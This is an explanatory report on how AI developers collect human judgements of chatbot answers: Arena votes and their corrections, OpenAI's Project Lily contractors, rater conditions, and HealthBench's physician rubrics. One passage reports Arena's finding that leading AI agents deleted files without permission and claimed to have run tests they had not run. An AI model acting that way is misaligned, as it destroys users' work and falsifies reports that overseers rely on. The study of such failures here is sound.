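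Training on real people's votes can also work well. In October 2026, Arena described a method for improving image generators using five million of its visitors' votes. It lifted one model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on the site's image ranking and another, Ideogram 4, past every open-source model listed there. The method also rewarded images for meeting written criteria, so the gains didn't come from the votes alone. The test was partly circular, since the ranking comes from the same kind of votes as the training data. This matters less for pictures than it would for medical advice, because people can usually see whether a picture is what they wanted.

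### Blind votes on Arena

Arena was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena before it took its present name in January 2026. Arena says its rankings count only votes cast before the site reveals the two models' names. Votes don't count when visitors choose the two models by name. Hiding the names stops people from voting for a company because they like it, unless they recognise its model's style.

On LMArena, the person who votes is nearly always the person who wrote the prompt. The site's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes the video rankings, added in August 2025, as the first in which several people could vote on the same pair of outputs. LMArena also publishes a version of the video rankings that counts only prompt writers' votes. Its text votes therefore come closer to end users' judgements than most research data.

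However, Arena's visitors are not typical users. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found more than 100 languages in its recent conversations, slightly more than half of which were in English, but the language figures don't show much about visitors' occupations or interests. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) described the audience of such sites as mostly tech enthusiasts. Some visitors clearly come to test the models. Arena discards votes from conversations in which people tried to identify the model, just under 4% of the total. It also limits how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes.

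In 2024, the site's creators compared voters with experts on matches between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. The experts used a search engine to check facts before choosing. Voters agreed with the experts in 72% to 83% of cases, only somewhat less often than the experts agreed with one another. That was encouraging, but the models are long out of date, and people agree more easily when one model is much stronger than the other.

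Random voting errors would only shrink the gaps between models, but a shared preference for longer answers would move models that write at length up the ranking.

### Correcting for style, sentiment and facts

Arena tries to separate style from the rest of an answer's appeal by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_j \beta_j (z_{Aj} - z_{Bj})\Big)$$

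Here *z*<sub>Aj</sub> is the amount of a style feature, such as length, in *A*'s answer, and *β*<sub>j</sub> is how strongly voters reward that feature. Suppose a model wins 60% of its matches with a rival, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and its answers are usually longer. If the extra length accounts for 0.30 of that gap, the corrected gap is only 0.11, and the model should win about 53% of matches between answers of equal length.

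In 2025, Arena added a similar correction for sentiment, because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones and it wanted to know whether this won them votes.

These corrections remove a feature's advantage even when the feature made the answer better. Extra length may be padding or a warning that the shorter answer left out, and warmth may be flattery or what a grieving person needed. Arena says that rewarding style isn't wrong, since a chatbot has to communicate well, but it worries more that good style will hide clear mistakes.

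In July 2026, it began to look for those mistakes directly. It picks a random sample of matches, extracts the claims in each answer that someone could check on the web, and has AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins the match for accuracy. If only one answer makes checkable claims and they are sound, the match is a tie, but if they are false, that answer loses. Arena then fits a single score for each model by minimising

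$$(1 - w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

where each *L* measures how badly the scores predict one set of results. The default weight for accuracy, *w*, is 25%. Visitors have to switch the correction on, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains, so the standard ranking still leaves it out.

Arena checked more than two million claims. In text conversations, 87% of claims were true, and the average answer contained about five checkable claims. If errors fell at random, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in the harder answers, so the true share may be lower, but voters must often be choosing between answers that contain mistakes.

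Models that did well with voters were only slightly more accurate than the others. Most of the top models fell as Arena gave more weight to accuracy, and Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply. OpenAI's models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady.

This fits the laboratory evidence that lay raters miss false statements, but it doesn't prove that Arena's voters miss them. They may notice a wrong date and still prefer the answer that solved their problem. The comparison also uses models' overall scores rather than individual votes, and mistakes by the AI checkers would weaken any link between votes and accuracy. A more direct test would count how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers, and check whether they still chose it after someone pointed out the error.

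Averaging also has drawbacks. It counts every false claim equally, so an answer with nineteen true claims and one false claim that a drug combination is safe is 95% accurate, the same as if the error were a wrong publication date. Omitting a vital warning doesn't lower an answer's accuracy. The 25% weight is also Arena's own choice.

### Models tuned to win votes

Companies that care about a ranking can build models to do well on it. In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released to the public. The ranking site said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version for human preference (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). The site also published more than 2,000 of the model's matches, added the public version to the ranking and tightened its rules.

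Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in a podcast interview, which Willison also quoted, that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be near the top. The version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower in the public vote. This shows that a company can raise its score by tuning a model to voters' tastes, but not that the released version was better. Zuckerberg also had an obvious reason to play down a ranking on which his model was doing poorly.

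At the end of that month, a group of researchers published a broader critique. They objected that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and they counted 27 private versions Meta tried before releasing Llama 4. They also argued that these companies received far more of the voting data than others and could use it to tune their models further.

Publishing the best of many results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. After 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a version's score has a standard error of about 11 points on Arena's scale. By luck alone, the best of ten equal versions will score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points. The top models' scores are often closer together than that. If the versions really differ, part of the company's advantage comes from picking the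 one voters like best rather than from luck.

Arena defends private testing in its FAQ, arguing that AI companies try many variations behind closed doors anyway, and that testing them on the site lets the public influence which ones go forward. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still let any company test several versions anonymously. A company that wants a score before a model's public launch must confirm in writing that it will release the version tested. Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

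The written confirmation addresses what went wrong in the Llama 4 case. New votes reduce the effect of luck, because a version that was only lucky the first time won't be lucky again, although any early votes that stay in the calculation will preserve some of its advantage. Neither rule affects a model that its developer has tuned to voters' tastes and then actually releases, because the same sort of voters will still like it.

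The rules only partly address the complaint about data. Arena shares conversations with the companies whose unreleased models it tests, and it may show new and leading models to visitors more often. It weights the votes so that this doesn't bias the scores, but a company whose models appear more often still learns more about what voters like. Arena also publishes its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check part of its work.

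Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks, which gives outsiders more reason to check its rankings. It raised $150 million in January 2026 and said in June that its sales had reached a rate of $100 million a year. Arena now has much more to lose by offending a customer, though this doesn't show that any customer has received a better rank.

### Expert questions on Arena

Arena launched a separate ranking called Arena Expert in November 2025, but no separate panel of specialists votes in it. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes the ranking as including only the hardest prompts from expert users, and an Arena help page says that "expert contributors" wrote the prompts. The site lists Arena Expert as one of several categories. LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories* explains that a category ranking uses the same method as the overall one, but only with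 conversations from that category. The person who writes a text prompt also votes on the answers, so selecting the prompts for a category also selects its voters.

Neither description mentions any check on people's qualifications. A student who pastes in a question from a graduate physics course may have submitted an expert-level prompt without being able to judge the answers, while a pharmacist who asks for a birthday poem would count as an ordinary user. Still, many people who ask very hard questions probably know the subject. They also know why they asked, so their votes can combine a specialist's knowledge with a user's.

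Model rankings on LMArena differed considerably between general and expert prompts. LMArena compared 139 models using data from 1 December 2025, with its style correction applied. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were about even on general prompts, at 1460 and 1465, but Opus led by 1545 to 1440 on expert prompts. With that 105-point lead, Opus would win about 65% of their matches. Versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones. Models that reason at length before they answer scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while other models scored a median of 9 points lower.

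LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. Those standards may explain the gaps, but the questions also changed along with the voters. A model that is better at difficult problems would gain on difficult prompts even if the voters' standards stayed the same. Separating the two explanations would require showing both groups the same answers, as the experiments on fiction did.

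Scale AI, which supplied some of InstructGPT's contractors, launched a rival site, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025. It sorts voters instead of prompts, with rankings by region, profession and age group. Its voters are unpaid but get free access to leading models. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 100,000 of its matches and found that people's professions affected which models they preferred, and that the topic of the question didn't fully account for this. If so, some of the change on Arena Expert may well come from the voters. But Scale competes with Arena and benefits if people believe it matters who votes, so an independent test would be more convincing.

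Professionals' ratings don't always reflect their expertise. A lawyer may prefer a model because it drafts letters in a familiar style, which is a good reason for lawyers to use it but isn't evidence that it states the law correctly.

### What clicks leave out

By late 2026, Arena no longer relied on votes alone. According to its own announcement, it began in July to publish estimated scores for new models still awaiting human votes. In October it released an "Alignment Index" based on 90,000 sessions of AI agents carrying out tasks for people. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they had not done. If an agent falsely tells a user that a program passed all its tests, the user has no reason to vote against it, but someone who examines the session record can see that the agent ran no tests.

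Records of what the AI system did can't show what the user would have wanted on reflection. Suppose two people receive the same encouraging reply about opening a café, and both click thumbs up. One has already checked the costs with an accountant and wanted some encouragement before signing the lease. The other is about to put her savings into a plan she has barely examined and would have wanted the reply to question it. The developer sees the same click from both and may have no other data that distinguishes them.

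Watching users for longer helps only to a limited extent. OpenAI's user trials measured usage as well as ratings, but people often return to things they would like to give up. If the second person comes back every evening for more encouragement, she will look like a satisfied customer. If the café fails and she stops using the chatbot, the developer won't know whether she blames its advice, the rent or the weather.

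To learn what users would prefer on reflection, a developer has to ask them again, either some weeks later or after telling them what an answer left out. Asking a random sample of users could show which kinds of questions people tend to change their minds about. Such surveys would miss many people who had left the service, including some of those it had served worst. People who had followed bad advice might also defend it because admitting the mistake would be painful.

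## Surveys and reports on the people who do the rating

Developers also pay people to read users' conversations and judge the answers, which gives them far more detail than a click does. The quality of these judgements depends partly on how much time the raters have, how clear their instructions are and whether they care about the work. Most public information on these factors comes from leaked documents, interviews and surveys of workers, and almost none of it measures the quality of the labels.

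### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media revealed how OpenAI has people rate ChatGPT's answers to real users. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents, real prompts and an interview with someone who works on the prompts. Hundreds of contractors read users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and then rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies.

Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, summarises the procedure. A contractor picks a task, reads the prompt and writes one sentence about what the user was trying to achieve. The contractor then compares four answers and notes at least three points on which they match or depart from the behaviour OpenAI wants. The contractor gives each answer a score from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and explains the choice in writing. Medical, legal and financial answers that cite no sources get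 extra scrutiny.

The standards mostly concern how answers are written. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, contractors check whether an answer addresses the question and whether it is patronising, flattering or full of emojis and "AI-speak". ChatGPT may say it found some information, but not that it likes to do something "as a chef". Contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, so Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team does.

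A contractor given the ibuprofen question would probably summarise the woman's aim correctly. He might mark down the friendly answer for citing no source, but he would penalise the dangerous advice only if the mistake was obvious to him, and to most people it isn't. Much then depends on how OpenAI combines his scores with any separate check of accuracy. Coyne's separate pipelines raise the same weighting problem.

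These contractors judge other people's conversations by OpenAI's standards, which is extension in Coyne's sense. They try to see the request as the user did only when writing the one-sentence summary. The summary is a guess, but a second reviewer can use it to tell whether a low score came from a misunderstanding. Some prompts also come with a summary of the user's earlier chats, including interests and occasionally location. InstructGPT's contractors had no such background, and the film-recommendation experiment suggests that knowing more about the user can change a rater's scores considerably.

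Letting contractors read users' prompts puts users' privacy at risk. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that OpenAI says it hides usernames and filters conversations to remove names, addresses and other identifying details. OpenAI conceded that the filter can miss unusual details, especially in short conversations. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not directly answer. After publication, it pointed to a page on its site that mentions human review to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old.

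Other companies do similar work. Anthropic confirmed that people review conversations to improve Claude, though accounts differ on consent. IBTimes Australia reports that the review covers only users who opted in, while Punto Informatico reports that it covers everyone who hasn't opted out. Google discloses human review of Gemini chats more openly. Contractors for Meta have also read private details in users' chats. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company deliberately limits what contractors see, although some personalisation projects allow access to personal information.

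The privacy settings also affect whose questions the contractors see. OpenAI's setting is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for business and education accounts, so Project Lily's prompts probably come mostly from personal accounts. The sample also excludes people who worry enough about privacy to turn the setting off.

### Contractors who let AI do the rating

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published eight days after the first report, described contractors on OpenAI projects who were fired for having AI do their work. Cox spoke to three contractors, two of whom knew of such dismissals. One of them said that people used AI this way "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. One contractor admitted to it, saying they "just needed a little boost", and shared what they said was a termination letter about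 the "authenticity" of their work.

Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

These accounts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. According to one internal document, some projects have more than 10,000 contractors, so "tons" of them could mean 50 people or 2,000. The number caught is also a poor guide to the total, because the checks catch some kinds of cheating more easily than others. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation such as frequent em dashes, and suspiciously fast work. These signs can expose someone who pastes in an AI-written explanation, but they are much less likely to expose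 someone who asks a chatbot which answer is best and then explains the choice in his own words.

The internal rules bar reviewers from using AI-detection software, which they call unreliable, or any other AI tool, even Grammarly. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. This is sensible, but if cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate reviewer will wrongly suspect many honest people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers catch 80% of them but wrongly suspect 5% of the rest. They will suspect 40 cheats and about 48 honest contractors. A vendor that dismissed everyone under suspicion would lose more honest raters than dishonest ones, and those who remained might start writing clumsily to avoid suspicion.

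Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies and admitted to choosing answers at random without paying attention, or picking the worst one on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

Suppose attentive raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If one label in ten comes from someone choosing at random, overall accuracy falls to 77%. If those labels come instead from someone who deliberately picks the answer that seems worse, it falls to 74%. The better answer still wins most comparisons in both cases, so a reward model would learn the right preference from somewhat weaker evidence. One saboteur among hundreds of raters would barely matter, but several could if they all worked on the same small specialist project.

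Secret use of AI could do more damage because contractors who use the same chatbot would make the same mistakes. If a third of contractors consult a chatbot that rates long, confident answers higher, a third of the labels will be biased towards such answers, and buying more labels won't remove the bias. OpenAI hires people partly to correct its models' habits, such as flattery, and a contractor who copies a chatbot's verdict may be reinforcing those habits. Cox's reporting doesn't show that this has made any OpenAI model worse.

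### Time limits and unclear instructions

The best-known survey figures on American raters' conditions come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA). The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025, interviewed 15 of them, and published the results on 30 September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025, press release).

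The union wants these workers to organise and lawmakers to protect them, and it found respondents through social media and worker networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Respondents' jobs also ranged from rating chatbot answers to checking search results and writing content. The percentages therefore describe only the people who replied and are not reliable estimates for all American raters. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about eight points.

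Of these workers, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of that group felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 14% of all respondents found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, and 36% found them very unclear. Similarly, 15% called their training highly effective, and 36% called it not effective.

According to the executive summary, 87% of respondents are "regularly" assigned tasks for which they lack adequate training, but that figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". In the detailed results, 46% said they were given such tasks several times a week or more, and another 37% said it happened sometimes, meaning at least once a month. A developer deciding how much to worry about its labels should use the 46% figure, which is still a lot.

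In the interviews, workers described time limits that might affect their labels. A worker at Telus, which supplies raters to Google, had five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. If he took ten minutes, he was paid for five. At $14 an hour, which two Telus workers reported earning, taking ten minutes cuts the effective wage to $7 an hour. A former worker at Outlier, a rating platform owned by Scale AI, had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a worker who ran past the maximum time lost the whole payment.

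Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes the *Guardian*'s report on a rater of Google's AI products who had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and suffered panic attacks. Bianet, a Turkish news site, describes a communications expert it calls Victoria, who joined a project for a leading AI developer. The client then sharply cut the time for each task, and she was not paid for tasks that ran over. The workforce tripled, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks.

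Instructions can change just as suddenly. Victoria described shifting rubrics and team leaders who rarely answered questions. The Project Lily contractor, who was paid much better, also complained that the guidelines kept changing and contradicted one another. When rules change, as they did for InstructGPT, careful contractors may score the same answer differently in different weeks, and someone looking only at the agreement figures might blame the contractors.

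Such conditions probably make labels worse, but none of these accounts measures by how much. Wen's raters, who had three minutes for a long passage, approved many wrong answers, but the experiment had no group with more time. A developer could settle the question at little expense by randomly assigning contractors five, ten or twenty minutes for the same pairs, including some with known answers, and seeing where extra time stops helping.

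### From generalists to specialists

Early reporting on AI data work was mostly about very low pay. Time's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* described people who labelled toxic text, a different task from comparing answers. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ, shows that concern about data workers' conditions in Asia and Africa persists. It relies on desk research and consultations, not a new survey.

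Companies began to recruit people with particular skills. Outlier, which launched in 2023, hired journalists to draft test prompts and grade the factual accuracy and grammar of AI outputs, Nieman Lab reported. The clearest shift away from generalists came at xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, which emailed its generalist "AI tutors" on the evening of Friday 12 September 2025 to announce layoffs. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), citing Business Insider, put the number at 500 or more. That was about a third of a team of 1,500, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports that xAI promised to pay them until their contracts ended on 30 November.

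The next day, xAI said that its specialist tutors were "adding huge value" and that it would immediately increase their number tenfold, in fields including medicine, finance and safety. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) notes that the team had grown by about 700 since February, which is more than the number being laid off. The announcement is good evidence that xAI wanted more specialists, but it did not compare their labels with generalists' labels. Many of the generalists had also been sorting and describing raw data, work for which a medical degree would be little use.

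By 2026, the psychiatrist job listing that CBS News described asked applicants to design clinical scenarios and check answers against evidence-based standards. A screenwriter spent 30 hours a week judging the structure, characters and transitions in chatbots' stories. Bianet reports that Mercor's gross revenue reached an annual rate of about $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. Mercor was still advertising for generalists, though, and much of what Project Lily's contractors do requires good reading more than professional training.

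| Work | Reported hourly pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling toxic text in Kenya | Under $2 | Time's investigation |
| Data work in the US, 2025 | $15 | Median in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey |
| AI tutors at xAI, 2025 | $45 to $100 | xAI's website, via Entrepreneur |
| Project Lily, 2026 | Over $50 | One contractor |
| Generalists at Mercor, 2026 | $50 | Job listing, via CBS News |
| All AI training jobs at Mercor, 2026 | $105 | Mercor's stated average, via CBS News |
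| Psychiatry at Mercor, 2026 | Up to $350 | Job listing, via CBS News |

Raters' incomes have risen less than the table suggests, because advertised rates leave out unpaid time. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 26% of workers spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for such time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay makes about $11.76 an hour overall. More than half of respondents also took unpaid qualification tests. A specialist who earns $105 an hour but rarely gets a task has the same problem, as Victoria found.

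### What credentials buy

Many ordinary data workers already had degrees before developers began advertising for specialists. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes the work of Ter Hoeven, a researcher who surveyed more than 5,000 people on European platforms and was struck by how many were highly educated. Some were migrants, and others combined the work with caring for relatives. She offered the survey as a small task on the platforms, so it reached active workers, though perhaps not a representative sample of them.

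A vendor can also hire experts and not use their expertise. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a company had recruited biologists as experts but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. A former Outlier worker with a background in business said a reviewer without one had marked down their response. Managers told workers to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of dealing with appeals. These are only two people's accounts, but they suggest that a developer can ask its vendor whose label goes into the dataset when an expert and a non-expert reviewer disagree about a technical point.

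In December 2024, Google began asking contractors to rate Gemini's answers even on subjects outside their expertise. They could previously skip prompts if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that new guidance told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help it measure how well its systems work.

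That defence is reasonable if Google keeps the notes attached to the ratings and doesn't treat a score for style as a score for accuracy. A contractor can tell that answer B about ibuprofen is curt without knowing whether it is right. But if the form has only one overall score, he will base it on the style, which he can judge, and this will favour the warm answer.

Recruiters' methods may not find the most careful judges either. Applicants to companies like Mercor talk to an AI interviewer, which Bianet says assesses their pacing and enunciation as well as their technical answers. As Goldman warned, fluency is a weak sign of expertise. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of its talent pool. A low acceptance rate shows that many people want the work, but not that the interview selects those who will still be checking facts at the end of a long shift.

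Even a real expert has to pay attention. Suppose a rater examines a share *e* of the pairs properly and is right about those with probability *p*, and guesses on the rest. The rater's overall accuracy is

$$e\,p + \frac{1 - e}{2}$$

If an expert who is right 90% of the time hurries, examines only 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, their accuracy falls to 74%. A generalist who is right 75% of the time and examines every pair does slightly better. The developer would have paid for an expert and lost the benefit by setting the time limit too low.

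The comparison changes for answers with a hidden flaw if ordinary raters are right about only 40% of them, as in the earlier example. Giving the generalist more time won't help unless he also knows what to look up. The hurried expert would still be right about 74% of them if she can spot such flaws as easily as other mistakes. Credentials therefore matter most on questions that a careful non-expert would still get wrong, and they matter little for judging tone, clarity or whether an answer followed the user's instructions. Money alone doesn't secure raters' attention, as the AI-use scandal shows. Mercor says it hires people for their "expertise and judgement" but still has to remove some of them for using AI to make those judgements.

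### Whom the raters stand for

A contractor may be careful and well paid and still have different tastes from the people who use the product. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users around the world, and developers can't assume that a few hundred or even 10,000 contractors resemble them. When ratings depend on values or taste, the argument for having a representative public do the rating gives developers a reason to find out who their raters are.

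*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries, including samples designed to match the populations of Britain and the United States. Participants described their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI, then held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers. They wrote their own prompts, which makes them closer to end users than most paid raters are, although the researchers asked for many of the conversations to be about values or controversial subjects.

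In PRISM, model rankings depended partly on which participants the researchers counted. People from different backgrounds also chose to talk about different things. If participants in one country score a model lower, they may have different tastes, or they may have asked it about subjects it handles badly. A simple comparison of countries' scores can't separate these two causes.

DICES, a set of safety ratings published by Aroyo and colleagues in 2023, avoids this difficulty by having many people judge the same conversations. In one part, 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic groups each rated all 350 conversations. In the other, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, each of which received about 60 to 70 ratings. A related analysis by Homan and colleagues found that people's backgrounds affected what they considered unsafe, often through a combination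 of traits. For instance, the effect of gender depended on ethnicity and stood out most among South Asian and East Asian women. A developer that balanced its panel by gender alone could miss this pattern.

Collecting so many ratings per conversation is expensive, but it reveals disagreement that a small panel misses. If 30% of people consider a reply unsafe, three randomly chosen raters will all call it safe about a third of the time, and a majority of them will call it unsafe only 22% of the time. The developer would usually record the reply as safe without learning how many people disagree.

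A real difference between groups can still be a poor guide to how any one person will rate an answer. Suppose people in two countries give an answer average scores of 60 and 65 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20 within each country. A study with 500 people from each country would easily detect the gap. Yet country would account for only about 1.5% of the variation in scores, and a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring country would score the answer higher than a randomly chosen person from the other country just 57% of the time. Adding more countries to the panel would correct the average but do little for the many people who disagree with others in their own country. A setting they can change themselves might serve them better.

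In August 2025, OpenAI compared public judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked answers to prompts that involved values, and OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers by the Spec. OpenAI reported that the two sets of rankings largely agreed, and used some of the disagreements to revise the Spec.

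This tests the company's standards more directly than asking contractors whether an answer follows them, because participants could reject the standards themselves. But OpenAI wrote the Spec, ran the comparison and decided which objections to accept. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. Broad agreement may also partly reflect the choice of prompts and answers, since people can agree on most everyday requests and be deeply divided about a few subjects. An average across all prompts would make those divisions look small.

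Public rankings can use representative samples too. Prolific, the recruitment company that supplied participants for several of the experiments described earlier, publishes one called HUMAINE. More than 23,000 people in Britain and the United States talked to pairs of models, and Prolific weighted the results to match each country's census. This corrects for one weakness of Arena, whose raters are self-selected. Participants' preferences differed more by age than by the other characteristics Prolific examined. Prolific sells access to participants, so it has an interest in showing that the choice of sample matters.

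HUMAINE's participants declared a tie in only about 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in about 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe in most of those conversations, or participants may have had no way to tell which was safer. Matching the sample to the census doesn't help determine which explanation is right, because most members of a perfectly representative panel would still miss a hidden error about warfarin.

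## Trials that combine users, contractors and experts

A panel that represents the public can miss a dangerous drug interaction, and pharmacists can misjudge what patients find clear. Instead of giving either group the whole job, developers can ask experts to write criteria for an AI judge to apply, collect criteria from several groups, send experts only the hardest items, or train an AI judge to imitate experts. Coyne recommends separate pipelines on principle, but most of these designs are meant to save experts' time.

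### Physicians write the criteria

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer health questions. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all and a median of 11 per conversation. The conversations came from AI models and from people deliberately testing for weaknesses, so the physicians generally could not ask a real user what he or she had wanted.

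Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. A response gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1, acting as the AI judge, decides whether the response meets each criterion. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, set out how the points become a score:

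$$s = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} w_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here *w*<sub>i</sub> is the number of points for criterion *i*, and *M* is the set of criteria the response meets. The denominator is the most points any response could earn. An invented rubric for the ibuprofen question shows how this works.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A (friendly) | Answer B (curt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her not to take ibuprofen with warfarin | +8 | No | Yes |
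| Explains the risk of bleeding | +5 | No | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol and asking a pharmacist | +4 | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges that she is in pain | +3 | Yes | No |
| Says ibuprofen is fine with food | −8 | Yes | No |
| Score | out of 20 | −5/20 = −0.25 | 17/20 = 0.85 |

A model's overall score is its average over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative. A model that gave one answer like A and one like B would score 0.30.

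The points show the trade-off between safety and warmth, but someone still has to choose them. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians gave no clear reason for weighting one criterion above another, and instead takes its own criteria from medical guidelines. But a guideline on blood thinners, for example, is unlikely to settle how many points a kind opening should get.

Physicians also have to anticipate what a response might get wrong. Suppose a third answer repeats everything in B and then tells the woman to stop taking warfarin until her back is better, which could lead to a stroke. Nothing in the rubric covers that advice, so the answer still scores 0.85. HealthBench has some general criteria about false information that may catch such errors, but this depends on the AI judge knowing that the advice is dangerous, and the physicians were supposed to supply that knowledge.

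Agnoli and colleagues used the rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. In September 2026, they searched Google for 3,611 of HealthBench's questions. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The completeness score may be low partly because the physicians wrote the rubrics for chatbot conversations. Where a rubric named a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews made it, a figure that covers only the mistakes the physicians had predicted.

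### How closely the AI judge matches physicians

OpenAI had physicians check GPT-4.1's grading. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements, made by 186 of the 262 physicians. Two physicians usually judged whether a response met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The check used an F1 score, which falls when a judge misses responses that meet a criterion or credits ones that don't. OpenAI averaged the score over the two possible verdicts, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 judgements, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians against one another.

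GPT-4.1 therefore matched a physician's judgments about as well as another physician did. That standard is reasonable for replacing one physician but low for replacing a panel, which can average out its members' mistakes. The check also covered only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, so it is weaker evidence of how well the model grades the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual cases, such as whether a response gave the right dose of a particular drug.

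Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. By contrast, one of Jafari's three psychiatrists was much stricter than another about boundaries. Yes-or-no questions may leave less room for strictness than a five-point scale. The odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked relevant information or used ambiguous wording. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Fuller case descriptions might therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

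### Rubrics in another country and for another audience

A physician may leave something out of a rubric because people where she works take it for granted. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 of HealthBench's conversations for Japan, changing emergency numbers, insurance rules, drugs and treatment guidelines. They also had to change the logic of some criteria. For one question about cough syrup, if they had only substituted the name of the Japanese product, the criterion would have penalised a response for correctly describing that product's ingredients.

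They then graded responses from 18 models with both the adapted rubrics and a plain translation. The models ranked in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.82), but the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria that the researchers had modified. Simply rerunning the AI judge changed 7.3%. A developer who only wants to rank models could perhaps use the translation. Using it for training is riskier, because a model learns from individual verdicts, including the wrong ones.

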